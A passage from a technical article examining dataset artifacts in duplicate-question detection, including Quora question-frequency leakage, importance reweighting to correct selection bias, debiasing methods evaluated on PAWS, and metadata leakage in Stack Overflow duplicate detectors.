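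The ByteDance dataset is arguably as bad as Quora's. The three counts add less there, but the larger set of network features scores within one point of the LSTM.

The three counts have practically no effect on MSRP, where they add 0.2 points, or about four test pairs. On MultiNLI, the classifier using them does worse than the majority baseline, so what it learned from the training pairs didn't carry over to the test pairs.

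The two SICK rows use the same sentences and pairings. The counts help predict whether two sentences are closely related, but not whether one follows from the other. Uneven counts therefore create a cue only if they correlate with the label.

### Why would the counts predict the label?

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the added non-duplicates caused the pattern on Quora. If the "related questions" Quora added occur only a few times each, a question that occurs rarely will usually be in a non-duplicate pair.

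Suppose the original sample contained five wordings of one question, A to E, and all ten possible pairs among them. Each wording occurs four times, and any two of them share the other three as partners. Quora then adds three related but not duplicate questions and pairs each with A. Question A now occurs seven times and each related question once, and A shares no partners with any of them. A program could label all 13 pairs correctly with the rule "duplicate if they share a partner".

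The real data are messier, since the best classifier that didn't read the questions still got about one pair in five wrong. But Pang and colleagues found it useful to sort pairs by clique size, so the dataset must contain groups like the five wordings, though perhaps less tidy ones.

The paper acknowledges that its explanation is unproven. The group didn't know in detail how Quora had built the dataset, and the released file doesn't record where each pair came from, so it can't be used to check whether the cue disappears when the added pairs are left out. The Towards Data Science account offers a different guess, that Quora oversampled duplicates depending on how often a question occurred. This fits less well with Quora's statement that it started with too many duplicates and added non-duplicates.

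Part of the pattern may be real, as with the web-hosting questions on the webmasters site. But a question's count in the file also depends on how many pairs Quora chose to include, and a newly posted question has no such count.

The cause is better documented for SNLI, whose builders showed people a description of a scene and asked them to write one sentence for each of the three labels. Some writers reused the same sentence for many scenes. Zhang and colleagues found that the more often a second sentence occurs, the more likely it is to follow from the first, which makes sense because a vague sentence is true of many scenes.

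### Pairing each question with itself

A network that processes one pair at a time can't count how often a question occurs in the file. It could still learn part of the pattern during training, when it processes each question repeatedly with a label. If a question occurs once, in a pair labeled "not duplicate", the network may learn to associate its wording with that label.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM on the Quora data without the three features. They then paired each of the 517,970 distinct questions in the training set with itself. The correct label for such a pair is always "duplicate", and a network that compared only meanings should give every pair about the same score.

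When questions were paired with themselves, the network labeled 89.46% of the pairs as duplicates, averaged over ten training runs, and wrongly rejected the other 55,000 or so. It tended to give lower duplicate scores to questions that occur only once in the dataset than to questions that occur more often, as expected from the pairing pattern.

The network's design makes this possible. The 2015 network for Ask Ubuntu measured the cosine similarity of its two summaries, which is always 1 for identical questions, so it would have passed this test automatically. Zhang and colleagues' network also processes both questions with the same weights, but then feeds the two summaries and their product into further layers. Those layers can learn almost any rule, including one that depends on the question itself as well as on the comparison.

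The experiment is good evidence that the network's scores vary with a question's frequency, but weaker evidence of why. All the questions came from the training set, so the network may have remembered some of them. It may also have learned that certain kinds of wording go with non-duplicates, which would affect new questions too. Or questions that occur once may contain more rare words and misspellings, which may make the network less sure regardless of the pairings. The paper doesn't compare frequent and rare questions of similar length and vocabulary, which would have helped rule out this last explanation.

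Self-pairs also differ from the contest's training data, which Lo and Lin note contain no pairs of identical questions. This could lower the scores in general, but it doesn't obviously explain why questions that occur once do worse than the rest.

*Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) repeats the self-pair test with BERT, a larger network trained on a great deal of other text before the Quora pairs. BERT rejected 2.4% of the identical pairs, and its successor RoBERTa rejected fewer than 1%. Yet BERT gave about 31% of the Quora duplicates a higher score than a question paired with itself.

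The paper explains these errors differently. BERT reads both questions as one long sequence, and nothing in its design makes their order irrelevant. Swapping the order changed its answer for 3.7% of Quora pairs. The amount of word overlap in the training data also seemed to matter. When the researchers added pairs of identical questions to the training set, BERT labeled all such pairs correctly. It also made no such errors after training on MSRP, where most sentences occur only once but paired sentences are very similar.

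These results show that a model can fail on identical questions for reasons unrelated to the pairing pattern. They don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' main finding about the difference between rare and frequent questions, because the 2020 paper doesn't sort BERT's errors by frequency. But they suggest that stronger models are less affected, at least on this test.

### What 79.63% means for models that read the text

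The three-point gap between the two scores doesn't show how much of the LSTM's 82.58% comes from reading the questions rather than from the pairing pattern. The three features need the complete list of pairs, which the LSTM never gets, and two classifiers can have similar scores while being right about different pairs.

If one classifier is right on 79.63% of the pairs and the other on 82.58%, both could be right on as few as 62% or as many as 80%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 66%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the overlap.

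Text models can also predict the labels much more accurately than the counts alone. In *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, BERT reached 90.10% accuracy on Quora pairs. That isn't directly comparable with the 79.63%, because the papers may have used different test sets. Zhang and colleagues warn on their code page that there are several versions of the Quora dataset, which aren't exactly the same. This matters more for the counts than for most measurements, because removing pairs from the file changes the features of the remaining pairs.

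Some text methods are affected by question counts more directly than the LSTM is. InData Labs point out that TF-IDF, a common way of weighting words by rarity, partly reflects question frequency. If a question occurs fifty times in the file, its words seem more common than if it were counted once, so they get less weight. A model with TF-IDF features can therefore pick up some of the sampling pattern even though its designer meant to give it only text.

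A more direct check would be to score a text model separately on the roughly 20% of test pairs for which the counts predict the wrong label. A model that relied on the pairing pattern should do much worse on those pairs, though some of them may also be harder. Zhang and colleagues took a related approach, giving such pairs more weight in both training and testing.

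## Correcting for selection bias by reweighting the pairs

Researchers can't delete the pairing pattern from Quora's data the way they deleted the duplicate notice from Ask Ubuntu questions. Removing pairs until the question counts stopped predicting the label would waste data, and each removal would change the counts again.

Zhang and colleagues kept every pair and gave each one a weight. Pairs that break the pattern, such as non-duplicates made of two frequent questions, get more weight than pairs that fit it. With the right weights, knowing how often the questions occur no longer helps predict the label. The group calls this leakage-neutral learning and uses the same weights to train a model and to score it.

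### The assumptions and the formula

The method imagines a larger collection of pairs, the target distribution, in which the pattern doesn't exist. It treats Quora's file as a lopsided sample from that collection. Besides its text, each pair has three properties:

- *Y* is the label, 1 for duplicates and 0 for non-duplicates.
- *L* stands for the selection features, here the two question counts and the number of shared partners. A small *l* is one combination of values.
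- *S* is the sampler's intention, 1 if the dataset's builder wanted a duplicate and 0 if the builder wanted a non-duplicate.

A pair gets into the dataset only if *S* = *Y*. For example, if the builder wants non-duplicates among rarely asked questions, any duplicates among them are left out.

The method assumes that *Y* is independent of *L* in the target distribution, so the share of duplicates does not vary with the counts. It also assumes that *S* depends only on *L*, so among pairs with the same counts, neither the wording nor the true label affects what the builder wants.

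Nobody recorded *S*, but its probability follows from the dataset. Let π be the share of duplicates in the target distribution, *s* the probability P(*S* = 1 | *l*), and *q* the observed share of duplicates among dataset pairs with features *l*. Duplicates get in with probability *s* and non-duplicates with probability 1 − *s*, so

*q* = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *s*))

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = *q*(1 − π) / (*q*(1 − π) + (1 − *q*)π)

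With equal priors, meaning that half the target pairs are duplicates, this reduces to *s* = *q*.

The weight of a pair with label *y* is 1 / P(*S* = *y* | *l*), which is 1/*s* for a duplicate and 1/(1 − *s*) for a non-duplicate. Suppose the priors are equal and 90 of 100 pairs with certain counts are duplicates. Each duplicate then gets a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11, and each non-duplicate gets 1/0.1 = 10. Both groups have a total weight of 100, so the counts no longer help predict the label. If the target share of duplicates is instead 37%, roughly that of Quora's file, the weights are 1.07 and 16.3, and the weighted share of duplicates falls from 90% to 37%.

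The same cancellation works for any measure of error. By the second assumption, a target pair gets into the dataset with probability P(*S* = *y* | *l*). Its frequency in the dataset is therefore its target frequency times that probability, divided by the overall share of pairs that get in, which is a constant. Multiplying by the weight cancels the probability, so the average weighted loss on the dataset equals the average loss on the target distribution, apart from the constant. This holds for accuracy too, so the weights can correct test scores as well as training.

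### From question counts to weights

In practice, the procedure has five steps:

1. Split the data into 100 parts. For each part, train random forests on the other 99 to predict the label from the three features. This gives an estimate of *q* for every pair from a classifier that never had that pair's label.
2. Convert each *q* into *s* with the formula above.
3. Compute the weights and rescale them to an average of 1. Zhang and colleagues chose π so that duplicates and non-duplicates kept their original shares of the total weight.
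4. Train and validate the text model with the weights.
5. Score it on the test set as the weight of the correctly labeled pairs divided by the total weight.

The weights ranged from 0.51 to 4,953. Multiplying the loss by such different numbers can make training unstable, so the group drew the pairs for each batch with probability proportional to their weights.

The normal version of the text model is the LSTM from the self-pair test, trained without the weights. The group also trained a corrected version with the weights and averaged ten runs of each.

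### What the correction changed

| Method | Ordinary scoring | Weighted scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 50.00% | 51.62% |
| Three counts, no text | 79.63% | 54.40% |
| Normal LSTM | 83.97% | 78.76% |
| Corrected LSTM | 82.90% | 80.11% |

Weighted scoring reduces the content-blind baseline's lead over the majority baseline from almost 30 points to under 3.

The normal LSTM loses only about five points. If it had relied mainly on the pairing pattern, its score should have fallen much closer to 54%, so most of its accuracy probably comes from the text. The five-point drop may even overstate its reliance on the pattern, since pairs that break the pattern could also be harder to judge.

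The corrected LSTM does about one point worse than the normal one under ordinary scoring and 1.35 points better under weighted scoring. This is what one would expect if it had stopped using part of the pattern. But the weighted test uses the same assumptions as the weighted training, so it can't confirm them. The group therefore also tested both models on data without Quora's pairing pattern:

| Test data | Normal LSTM | Corrected LSTM |
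|---|---|---|
| Quora questions paired with themselves | 89.46% | 92.62% |
| MSRP | 51.94% | 56.77% |
| SICK, relatedness | 64.95% | 66.05% |

The corrected model scores higher in all three comparisons, and its scores on the self-pairs vary less with how often a question occurs. However, the first two gains are weaker evidence of better understanding than they seem. Every self-pair is a duplicate, and about two-thirds of MSRP pairs are paraphrases, so a model could improve on both by answering "duplicate" more often. Keeping the total weight of each label fixed guards against this on Quora's own data, but not necessarily elsewhere. On MSRP, both models do worse than a program that always answers "paraphrase". SICK is close to balanced, so its small gain of 1.1 points is the clearest evidence of the three.

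### How far the argument holds

The largest weight shows how fragile the estimates are. Every weight is at least 1 before rescaling, and the rescaled weights range from 0.51 to 4,953, so the pair with the largest weight had an estimated chance of inclusion below 1 in 9,700. A random forest can't estimate such a small probability reliably, and halving the estimate would double the weight. If this pair is one of the roughly 384,000 training pairs, it fills about three of the 256 places in an average batch. The group published its weights, so anyone can check how many are this extreme. Errors in these estimates probably explain the content-blind baseline's remaining lead, as the group suggests.

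The second assumption is also doubtful for Quora. The company added pairs of "related questions" because they shared a subject, so the sampling depended partly on the text, which weights based on counts can't correct for.

The first assumption may not hold, because popular questions may really attract more duplicates. If they do, the weights remove some useful information along with the bias. The target distribution is a construction that nobody has observed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their assumptions fit Quora's data or how close the target is to real use. They suggest that dataset builders, who know how they sampled, publish official weights.

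A more general objection is that weights may hardly affect a large network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton found that weights mattered early in training but their effect faded, and for most weight ratios up to 256 to 1 it eventually disappeared. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments on a smaller scale and reached the same conclusion. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain theoretically why the effect fades when a network can separate the training data perfectly. Intuitively, a pair the network already classifies correctly with high confidence contributes almost no loss, whatever its weight.

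Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect with L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, but not with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network, also helped. Zhang and colleagues' LSTM has both dropout and batch normalization, and the two versions clearly behaved differently, so the weights still had an effect there. The result may not carry over to BERT or newer models, because the group tested only this older design, with fixed word embeddings.

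### The same weights on other data

The group soon adapted the method to natural language inference, where some datasets let a model guess the label from the second sentence alone. For these, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, used the weight 1 / P(*y* | *h*), where *h* is the second sentence. They also added a smoothing term ε to the weight:

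*w* = 1 / ((1 − ε) P(*y* | *h*) + ε)

With ε = 0.01, no weight can exceed 100 before rescaling. A similar cap would have tamed the extreme Quora weights.

Smoothing kept the weights from overcorrecting. On SNLI, the group trained a classifier on the second sentence only and measured its AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.85 without the correction, 0.53 with smoothing of ε = 0.01, and 0.48 with the correction but no smoothing. The last figure is below 0.5, which means the classifier learned a slightly reversed pattern.

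With ε = 0.01, the correction also lowered the score of a full model trained on SNLI from 86.98% to 78.94% on SNLI's own test set, and it raised the model's scores on two outside datasets, SICK and JOCI, by only 0.6 points each. A milder correction with ε = 0.1 removed less bias, but it lowered the SNLI score by less and raised the outside scores by more, about 1.4 points on SICK and 2.2 on JOCI.

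Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, applied the idea to programs that detect abusive comments. In one dataset, 57.4% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. They weight each comment by Q(*y*) / P(*y* | *z*), where Q(*y*) is the label's share in the target distribution and *z* records which identity terms occur. With equal priors, this is half the Quora weight. They also state that the method works only if every combination of label and feature has some chance of selection. If Quora's file had no non-duplicates for certain counts, reweighting could not restore them.

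### Other corrections for Quora pairs

Most later work on debiasing Quora models deals with word overlap. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found that a simple model could label almost 80% of the training pairs correctly from overlap features alone. The usual outside test is PAWS, a set of question pairs that share nearly all their words but mostly aren't duplicates.

Example reweighting, a common method, is closely related to the leakage-neutral weights. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) describes its weight as 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that a deliberately weak model assigns to the correct label. In the 90-to-10 example, a duplicate would get a weight of 0.1 and a non-duplicate 0.9. This is the same one-to-nine ratio as 1.11 to 10, so it balances the labels equally well. No weight can exceed 1, which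 avoids the extreme values, but strongly patterned groups count for much less in training. Those 100 pairs have a total weight of 18, compared with 50 for a group of the same size in which the weak model can only guess.

Other methods change the training signal. Confidence regularization teaches the model to be less sure of pairs that the weak model finds easy. DBR hides the words that a prediction depends on most and penalizes the model if its answer changes much. InterpoLL mixes the internal representation of an easy pair with that of a harder pair that has the same label. The scores below are for BERT. The first four rows come from *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The last comes from *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025), where uncorrected BERT scored 90.2% and 33.8%.

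| Training method | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 91.0% | 33.5% |
| Example reweighting | 85.2% | 57.4% |
| Confidence regularization | 89.0% | 43.0% |
| DBR | 90.7% | 41.8% |
| InterpoLL | 89.8% | 56.9% |

InterpoLL has the best trade-off here, with almost the same PAWS score as example reweighting and a much smaller loss on Quora. But the PAWS scores are still poor. In *Mind the Trade-off*, uncorrected BERT correctly labeled 96.9% of PAWS duplicates and 9.8% of non-duplicates, for an overall score of 33.5%. These figures imply that about 27% of the pairs are duplicates, so always answering "not duplicate" would score a little over 70%. Even the much larger T5-3B model reached only 65.1% with InterpoLL, up from 51.2%.

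Some of the improvement is also a shift toward answering "not duplicate". Product of experts trains the main model together with the weak one so that the main model learns mostly from the examples the weak one gets wrong. This raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered it on PAWS duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0% and on Quora duplicates from 88.4% to 80.8%. The average of the two PAWS figures still rose modestly, from 53% to 60%.

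Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GAPX*, attribute the problem to the non-duplicates, as Zhang and colleagues did. They argue that each dataset's builders find non-duplicates in their own way, so what a model learns from them doesn't transfer to other datasets. Their system trains one model on duplicates and another on non-duplicates, and relies less on the second when a pair looks unfamiliar. After training on 10,000 Quora pairs, it scored 69.5% on their version of PAWS, compared with 50.5% for BERT. On Quora it scored 71.0%, below BERT's 82.6%. A variant that sends familiar-looking pairs to a standard classifier scored 84.5% on Quora but lost most of the gain on PAWS, where it scored 54.3%.

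Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, object to cleaning training data at all, because subtle biases survive and become harder to detect. They propose training on the biased pairs and testing on the pairs that break the pattern. On Quora, the biased pairs made up 82% of the training set. Standard debiasing methods gave little or no improvement in this harder setting.

None of these methods uses the question counts, so their results are only indirect evidence about the pairing pattern. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020) changed the pairings in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, but to get more data rather than to remove bias. If A duplicates B and B duplicates C, they add A and C as a duplicate pair. If A duplicates B and B doesn't duplicate D, they add A and D as a non-duplicate pair. This enlarged the training set by about 60% and raised BERT's accuracy on the original test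 set from 90.35% to 90.61%.

It should also weaken the shared-partner cue. In the earlier example of five wordings and three related questions, two wordings share three partners, while a wording and a related question share none. After the additions, every related question has all five wordings as partners, so two wordings share six partners, and a wording and a related question share four. The rule "duplicate if they share a partner" no longer works, although a rule requiring more shared partners still would. Training the content-blind baseline on the enlarged file would show how much of the cue remains.

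## Tags, timestamps and user records: useful evidence or giveaway

Quora's file holds little besides the questions and their pairings. A Stack Exchange record also has tags, dates, votes, views, answers, comments and details about the asker. Researchers have used most of these fields to find duplicates. Whether a field is fair evidence depends largely on when the site wrote it. A data dump has each field as it stood on the dump date, often years after the question was posted.

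### Tags in DupPredictor and Dupe

Tags have the best claim to be fair evidence, because nobody can post a question on Stack Overflow without them. Zhang, Lo and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Factor Duplicate Question Detection in Stack Overflow*, used them in DupPredictor, a program that ranks earlier questions by their similarity to a new one. It computes the cosine similarity of the two titles, bodies, sets of tags and topic profiles. The topic profiles come from latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that describes a text as a mixture of themes, in this case 100 of them. DupPredictor then adds up the four similarities:

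score = 0.80 × title + 0.51 × body + 0.37 × tags + 0.01 × topics

Suppose two questions have a title similarity of 0.5, a body similarity of 0.2 and a topic similarity of 0.6. Each has three tags, and they share two, which gives a tag similarity of 0.67. The score is 0.40 (title) + 0.10 (body) + 0.25 (tags) + 0.01 (topic) = 0.76. With no tags in common, it would be 0.51.

The group chose the weights by starting from random values, trying each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and keeping whichever value gave the best recall-rate@20 on 300 training duplicates. They then tested the program on 1,228 other duplicates, searching about 1.9 million questions for the master of each. The master appeared in the top 20 for 50.6% of these duplicates using titles alone, 32.9% using bodies alone, 19.6% using tags alone and 7.8% using topics alone. Using all four together raised this to 63.8%.

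Ahasanuzzaman, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2016), in *Mining Duplicate Questions in Stack Overflow*, gave tags a larger role in their system, Dupe. It handles a new question as follows:

1. It collects the questions that share at least one tag with the new one and have at least one answer.
2. It ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare words more weight, and keeps the first 10,000.
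3. It computes seven cosine similarities for each candidate: title with title, title with body, body with title, body with body, tags with tags, title with tags, and code with code.
4. A logistic regression model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, estimates how likely each candidate is to be the master and sorts the list.

Dupe's recall-rate@20 ranged from 49.9% for C++ questions to 66.1% for Ruby, although Silva, Paixão and Maia, in *Duplicate Question Detection in Stack Overflow*, got much lower scores when they rebuilt both systems. The original paper breaks down the Ruby result:

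| Similarities used | Recall-rate@20 |
|---|---|
| Titles | 33.4% |
| Bodies | 32.8% |
| Tags | 26.0% |
| Titles, bodies and tags | 47.2% |
| Title with body, body with title, title with tags | 55.5% |
| All six | 63.5% |
| All six, plus code | 66.1% |

The paper credits the cross-field comparisons with catching words that appear in one question's title and the other's body. But one of them compares the newer question's body with the older question's title, which the duplicate notice copied into that body. The data come from September 2014, and the paper describes no step to remove the notice, so some of the gain may be leakage. DupPredictor has a similar problem. Its developers deleted the word "Duplicate" from titles because they expected it to inflate the scores, but they don't mention the notice in the body.

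Neither paper reports what happens when only the tags are removed. Zhang, Lo and colleagues removed the topics, which lowered their score by less than a point, and the Dupe breakdown has no row for titles and bodies without tags.

### When shared tags decide the label

How much tags reveal depends on how the dataset's builder chose the non-duplicates. In an invented example, a site covers 50 subjects of equal size, and each question has one tag naming its subject. Of 100 duplicate pairs, 90 share a tag, while only 2 of 100 random non-duplicate pairs do. The rule "duplicate if the tags match" gets 90 duplicates and 98 non-duplicates right, for an accuracy of 94%.

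Suppose the builder keeps only pairs with matching tags, 100 duplicates and 100 non-duplicates. The same rule now labels every pair a duplicate and scores 50%. A second, more specific tag might still help a little. If 40 of the duplicates and 20 of the non-duplicates share it, a rule based on that tag labels 40 duplicates and 80 non-duplicates correctly, for a score of 60%.

Botocan's (2022) bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Detecting Duplicate Stack Overflow Questions*, used a test set of 1,000 duplicate pairs and 1,000 random non-duplicate pairs. A logistic regression model combined the output of a text classifier with a tag score, which was the Jaccard coefficient of the two questions' tags.

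| Text classifier | Text only | Text and tags |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54.55% | 92.0% |
| SVM | 83.0% | 88.44% |

The first text classifier was barely better than guessing, so almost all of the 92.0% must come from the tags. The better text classifier led to a worse combined score. The combining model gave the SVM's output about twice the weight of the tags, which may have been too much.

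Botocan concludes that tags are very useful for finding duplicates. That is true of this dataset, but the thesis doesn't test non-duplicates that share tags, which a working system has to tell apart from duplicates. Dupe does face these pairs, because its first step discards every question without a common tag. After that step, tags can help its classifier only through what the remaining ones add. The step also prevents Dupe from ever finding a master that shares no tag with the new question.

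The tags in a dump aren't always the ones the asker chose, because users can edit them. Zhang, Lo and colleagues picked old questions so that their contents would have settled. This makes the data tidier, but a live system has to work with the first version of a question.

### Posting time

The site records a question's posting time immediately, so a live system has it too. A duplicate is normally newer than its master, and DupPredictor uses this order only to rule out later questions as candidates.

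The order of the questions in a pair can give away the label when duplicates and non-duplicates are collected differently. Suppose a builder lists every duplicate pair with the newer question first but puts randomly drawn non-duplicate pairs in random order. The rule "duplicate if the first question is newer" then gets all the duplicates and half the non-duplicates right, so it scores 75% on a balanced set. A model can apply this rule if it has dates or identifiers, and perhaps if the text mentions software versions. Botocan avoided the problem by always putting the question with the smaller identifier first.

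Dates can also predict labels because the share of duplicates changes over time. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues plotted the monthly share on Stack Overflow from August 2008 to September 2014 and found that it rose, jumping abruptly after September 2012. They attribute the jump to the site's growing popularity, but that would better explain a rise in the number of duplicates than in their share. Kaggle competitors found the opposite trend on Quora, with fewer duplicates among questions with higher identifiers. A model that learned either trend would do worse on the other site.

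Duplicate labels are also less complete for recent questions. DupPredictor's developers found 1,641 questions marked as duplicates in a dump from August 2012 and kept 1,528 after checking them by hand. In a dump from March 2017, Silva and colleagues found more than 22,000 duplicates from roughly the same posting period. They explain that users keep discovering duplicates among old questions. The search method probably accounts for part of the difference, since the later group used the links file and the earlier one looked for explicit marks. Even so, a missing duplicate label is weaker evidence that a question is not a duplicate when the question is recent.

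### Votes, views, answers and comments

These counts all start at zero when a user posts a question, so they give a live system no information about the new question. For the older question, the system has the counts up to that moment.

A dump instead contains the counts from years later, after the duplicate label has had time to affect them. Closing a question as a duplicate stops new answers to it and sends readers to the master through a link. Moderators can also merge the two questions, and the site then redirects visitors to the master automatically. A high view count on the older question may therefore be partly a result of the label. To use these fields fairly, a builder would have to reconstruct their values from when the newer question appeared. This is possible for answer counts because answers are dated, but Hoogeveen and colleagues list only a single total for views in CQADupStack.

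How strongly closure affects the answer count depends on how soon the question is closed. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues found that only 29% of duplicates were closed within ten hours and almost 65% took more than a day. Many duplicates therefore had time to collect answers before they were closed, so a low answer count is a weaker clue that a question is a duplicate. But the true delays may be shorter, because the group measured them using the date of the duplicate link. If the company did add links for old closures in 2013, as a Meta commenter reported, those links may have the wrong date.

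Dupe requires a master question to have an answer, which is sensible on a live site. In a data dump, though, this rule can let in a question that got its first answer only after the duplicate was posted. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers checked the dates.

### The user who asked

A user's reputation is already available when they post, and it seems to predict duplicates well. In the Dupe paper, users with fewer than 100 points posted one duplicate for every 6.4 questions, while those with more than 10,000 points posted one for every 270.

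This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The table appears to cover only users with at least one duplicate, since it lists 43,929 users and 50,384 duplicates in the lowest group. If so, a user who asked one question is included only if that question was a duplicate, which raises the rate for people who ask few questions. The table also lists almost 800 questions per user in the top group, which is so high that the count may include answers. Reputation in a dump also includes points that users earned after posting, so some of the experienced users were beginners when they posted.

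The asker's reputation matters much more for classification than for ranking. It can be evidence that a question has been asked before, but it is the same whichever older question a program considers. In a weighted sum, it therefore changes every candidate's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

### Finding wrongly flagged duplicates

Researchers use metadata on purpose in one task, finding questions that users closed as duplicates by mistake. Hoogeveen, Bennett and colleagues (2018) took on this task in *Detecting Misflagged Duplicate Questions in Community Question-Answering Archives*. In one case, a user asked how to move a Grand Theft Auto 5 account from an Xbox 360 to a PlayStation 4, and others closed the question as a duplicate of one about moving an account from a PlayStation 3 to an Xbox. The transfers go in opposite directions and involve different generations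 of console, so the old answer doesn't help.

The group took pairs from the twelve CQADupStack sites, using a newer dump from December 2016. They treated a question as wrongly flagged if users had reopened it. The test set had 9,408 pairs that stayed closed and 380 that were reopened. For comparison, they built a second dataset of almost the same size from CQADupStack, with 380 duplicates and 9,407 non-duplicates in its test set.

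A program that always gave the common answer would be 96% accurate on either set, so the paper reports F1 for the rare class. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that belong to the rare class) and recall (the share of rare-class pairs that the program flags), and is high only if both are high.

The metadata for each question included its length, votes, views, answers and comments, along with its author's reputation and activity. To find wrongly flagged duplicates, the group also used the number of people who voted to close, the identity and record of the deciding voter, whether that voter had a gold badge, and the time between posting and closure. The text features came from three methods that compare the wording or learned representations of the two questions. Random forests gave these results:

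| Features | Wrongly flagged: F1 | Wrongly flagged: AUC | Ordinary duplicates: F1 | Ordinary duplicates: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.683 | 0.922 | 0.755 | 0.991 |
| Text only | 0.000 | 0.634 | 0.365 | 0.826 |
| Both | 0.686 | 0.908 | 0.756 | 0.988 |

With text alone, the classifier didn't correctly identify a single reopened question. Hoogeveen, Bennett and colleagues suggest that wrong flags may have more to do with user behavior than with understanding text. Their error analysis gives a reason to doubt this, because better text understanding should help with many of the metadata classifier's errors. In 30% of them, the two questions differed only subtly, and in another 20% they asked different things about the same topic. The text methods of 2018 were also fairly weak.

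The result for ordinary duplicates has a more serious problem. One feature is the number of questions that a question "is flagged as a duplicate of", which is always at least one for the newer question in a duplicate pair. The group left out the reverse count, the number of duplicates a question has, because it would bias the classification, but the same objection applies to the count they kept.

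The paper appears to use the duplicate count for both tasks. It reports 57 metadata features for wrongly flagged duplicates and 43 for ordinary ones. The difference of 14 equals the nine features of the deciding voter plus the five of the flagged pair, so the duplicate count cannot also have been dropped from the second set.

By a rough calculation, the duplicate count could explain most of the random forest's success. According to the CQADupStack figures, about 5% of questions on the twelve sites are duplicates. A program that labels a pair a duplicate whenever the newer question is flagged as a duplicate of anything would find all 380 duplicates. It would also mislabel about 480 of the 9,407 non-duplicates, if those contain flagged questions at the usual rate. Its F1 would be 0.61 and its AUC 0.97, compared with the random forest's 0.755 and 0.991.

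The paper also gives logistic regression with all features an F1 of 0.980 and an AUC of 0.937 on ordinary duplicates. These figures can't both be right, because an F1 of 0.980 requires finding at least 96% of the duplicates with almost no false alarms, which would put the AUC at 0.96 or higher. One of the figures is probably a misprint.

The result for wrongly flagged duplicates is more believable, though it may still be too high. The group estimated user statistics as of the posting date but had no such values for answer and comment counts, which they acknowledge may depend on the wrong flag. A reopened question can receive answers again, so a high count can result from the reopening that the program is supposed to predict. The voting features don't have this problem, because they exist as soon as the question is closed. A test with only those features would show what a tool could do at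 that point, but the paper reports results only for all the metadata together.

### "Related" questions as negatives

If a dataset builder takes hard negatives from Stack Exchange's automatic list of related questions, the tag cue can even reverse. Nearly every such negative could share tags with its partner, while some duplicates that people picked won't. A model might then learn that very similar tags signal a non-duplicate.

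The list also contains real duplicates. Zhang, Lo and colleagues checked it for their 1,228 test questions and found the master among the first ten entries for 37.9% of them. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues got between 22% and 27%, depending on the programming language. These questions all had known masters, which a dataset builder could remove from the negatives. But the list may contain the masters of unflagged duplicates just as often, and those pairs would be wrongly labeled as negatives.

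The selection rule has changed too. According to a later answer on Meta Stack Exchange, the list now comes from the "More Like This" function of the search program Elasticsearch. Negatives collected in different years may therefore have different patterns. Commenters there complain that the suggestions are rarely related to the question, so the list doesn't guarantee hard negatives either.

The related labels in CQADupStack may not come from this list. Hoogeveen and colleagues describe them as Stack Exchange's automatic suggestions, but according to the 2018 paper, the community indicated which questions were related. If the labels come from the links file in the public dump, people chose the pairs by mentioning one post in another.

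Using such links as negatives has its own risks. *LinkSO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes links in answers, which supply outside knowledge, from links in questions, which often explain how one question resembles or differs from another. An asker who explains the difference provides a good hard negative, although the explanation may reveal the label. A link in a comment is less reliable, because it may come from the automatic comment that proposes a master. If too few other users vote to close the question, the link could remain in the data as an ordinary link between two real duplicates.

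### A moderation tool or a language test?

There is a good case for letting a moderation tool use every field available at the time of the decision. Stack Overflow's *A look under the hood* (2025) describes how reviewers kept writing the same comments, including that a question was a duplicate, and how the company used machine learning to automate some of this feedback. A tool like that only needs to be right often enough to save people work. There is no reason to ignore the deciding voter's record if it helps find closures that deserve a second look.

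Using reputation is harder to justify, even if it is accurate. Hoogeveen, Bennett and colleagues point out that wrong flags especially frustrate new users. A program that learned to distrust low reputation would probably flag more of those users' questions, including some that nobody had asked before. DupPredictor's developers also worry that people would find it hard to trust a program that only predicts whether a question is a duplicate, so they prefer to show a list of likely masters that users can check themselves.

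A website can fairly use tags that the asker chose before anyone assigned a label, but in a test of language understanding, a 92% score that comes mostly from tags is very little evidence that the model can compare two questions. Removing the tags from the input doesn't fully solve this if the non-duplicate pairs are random, because the text usually reveals the subject too. The dataset builder also needs non-duplicates about the same subject, and a metadata-only score would show how much the remaining fields still reveal about the labels.

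Metadata may also be less useful on other sites. Hoogeveen, Bennett and colleagues note that Stack Exchange has unusually engaged users, many with thousands of posts, while some forums have few returning users and others don't record the same fields.

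## Reproductions, later data and transfer to other sites

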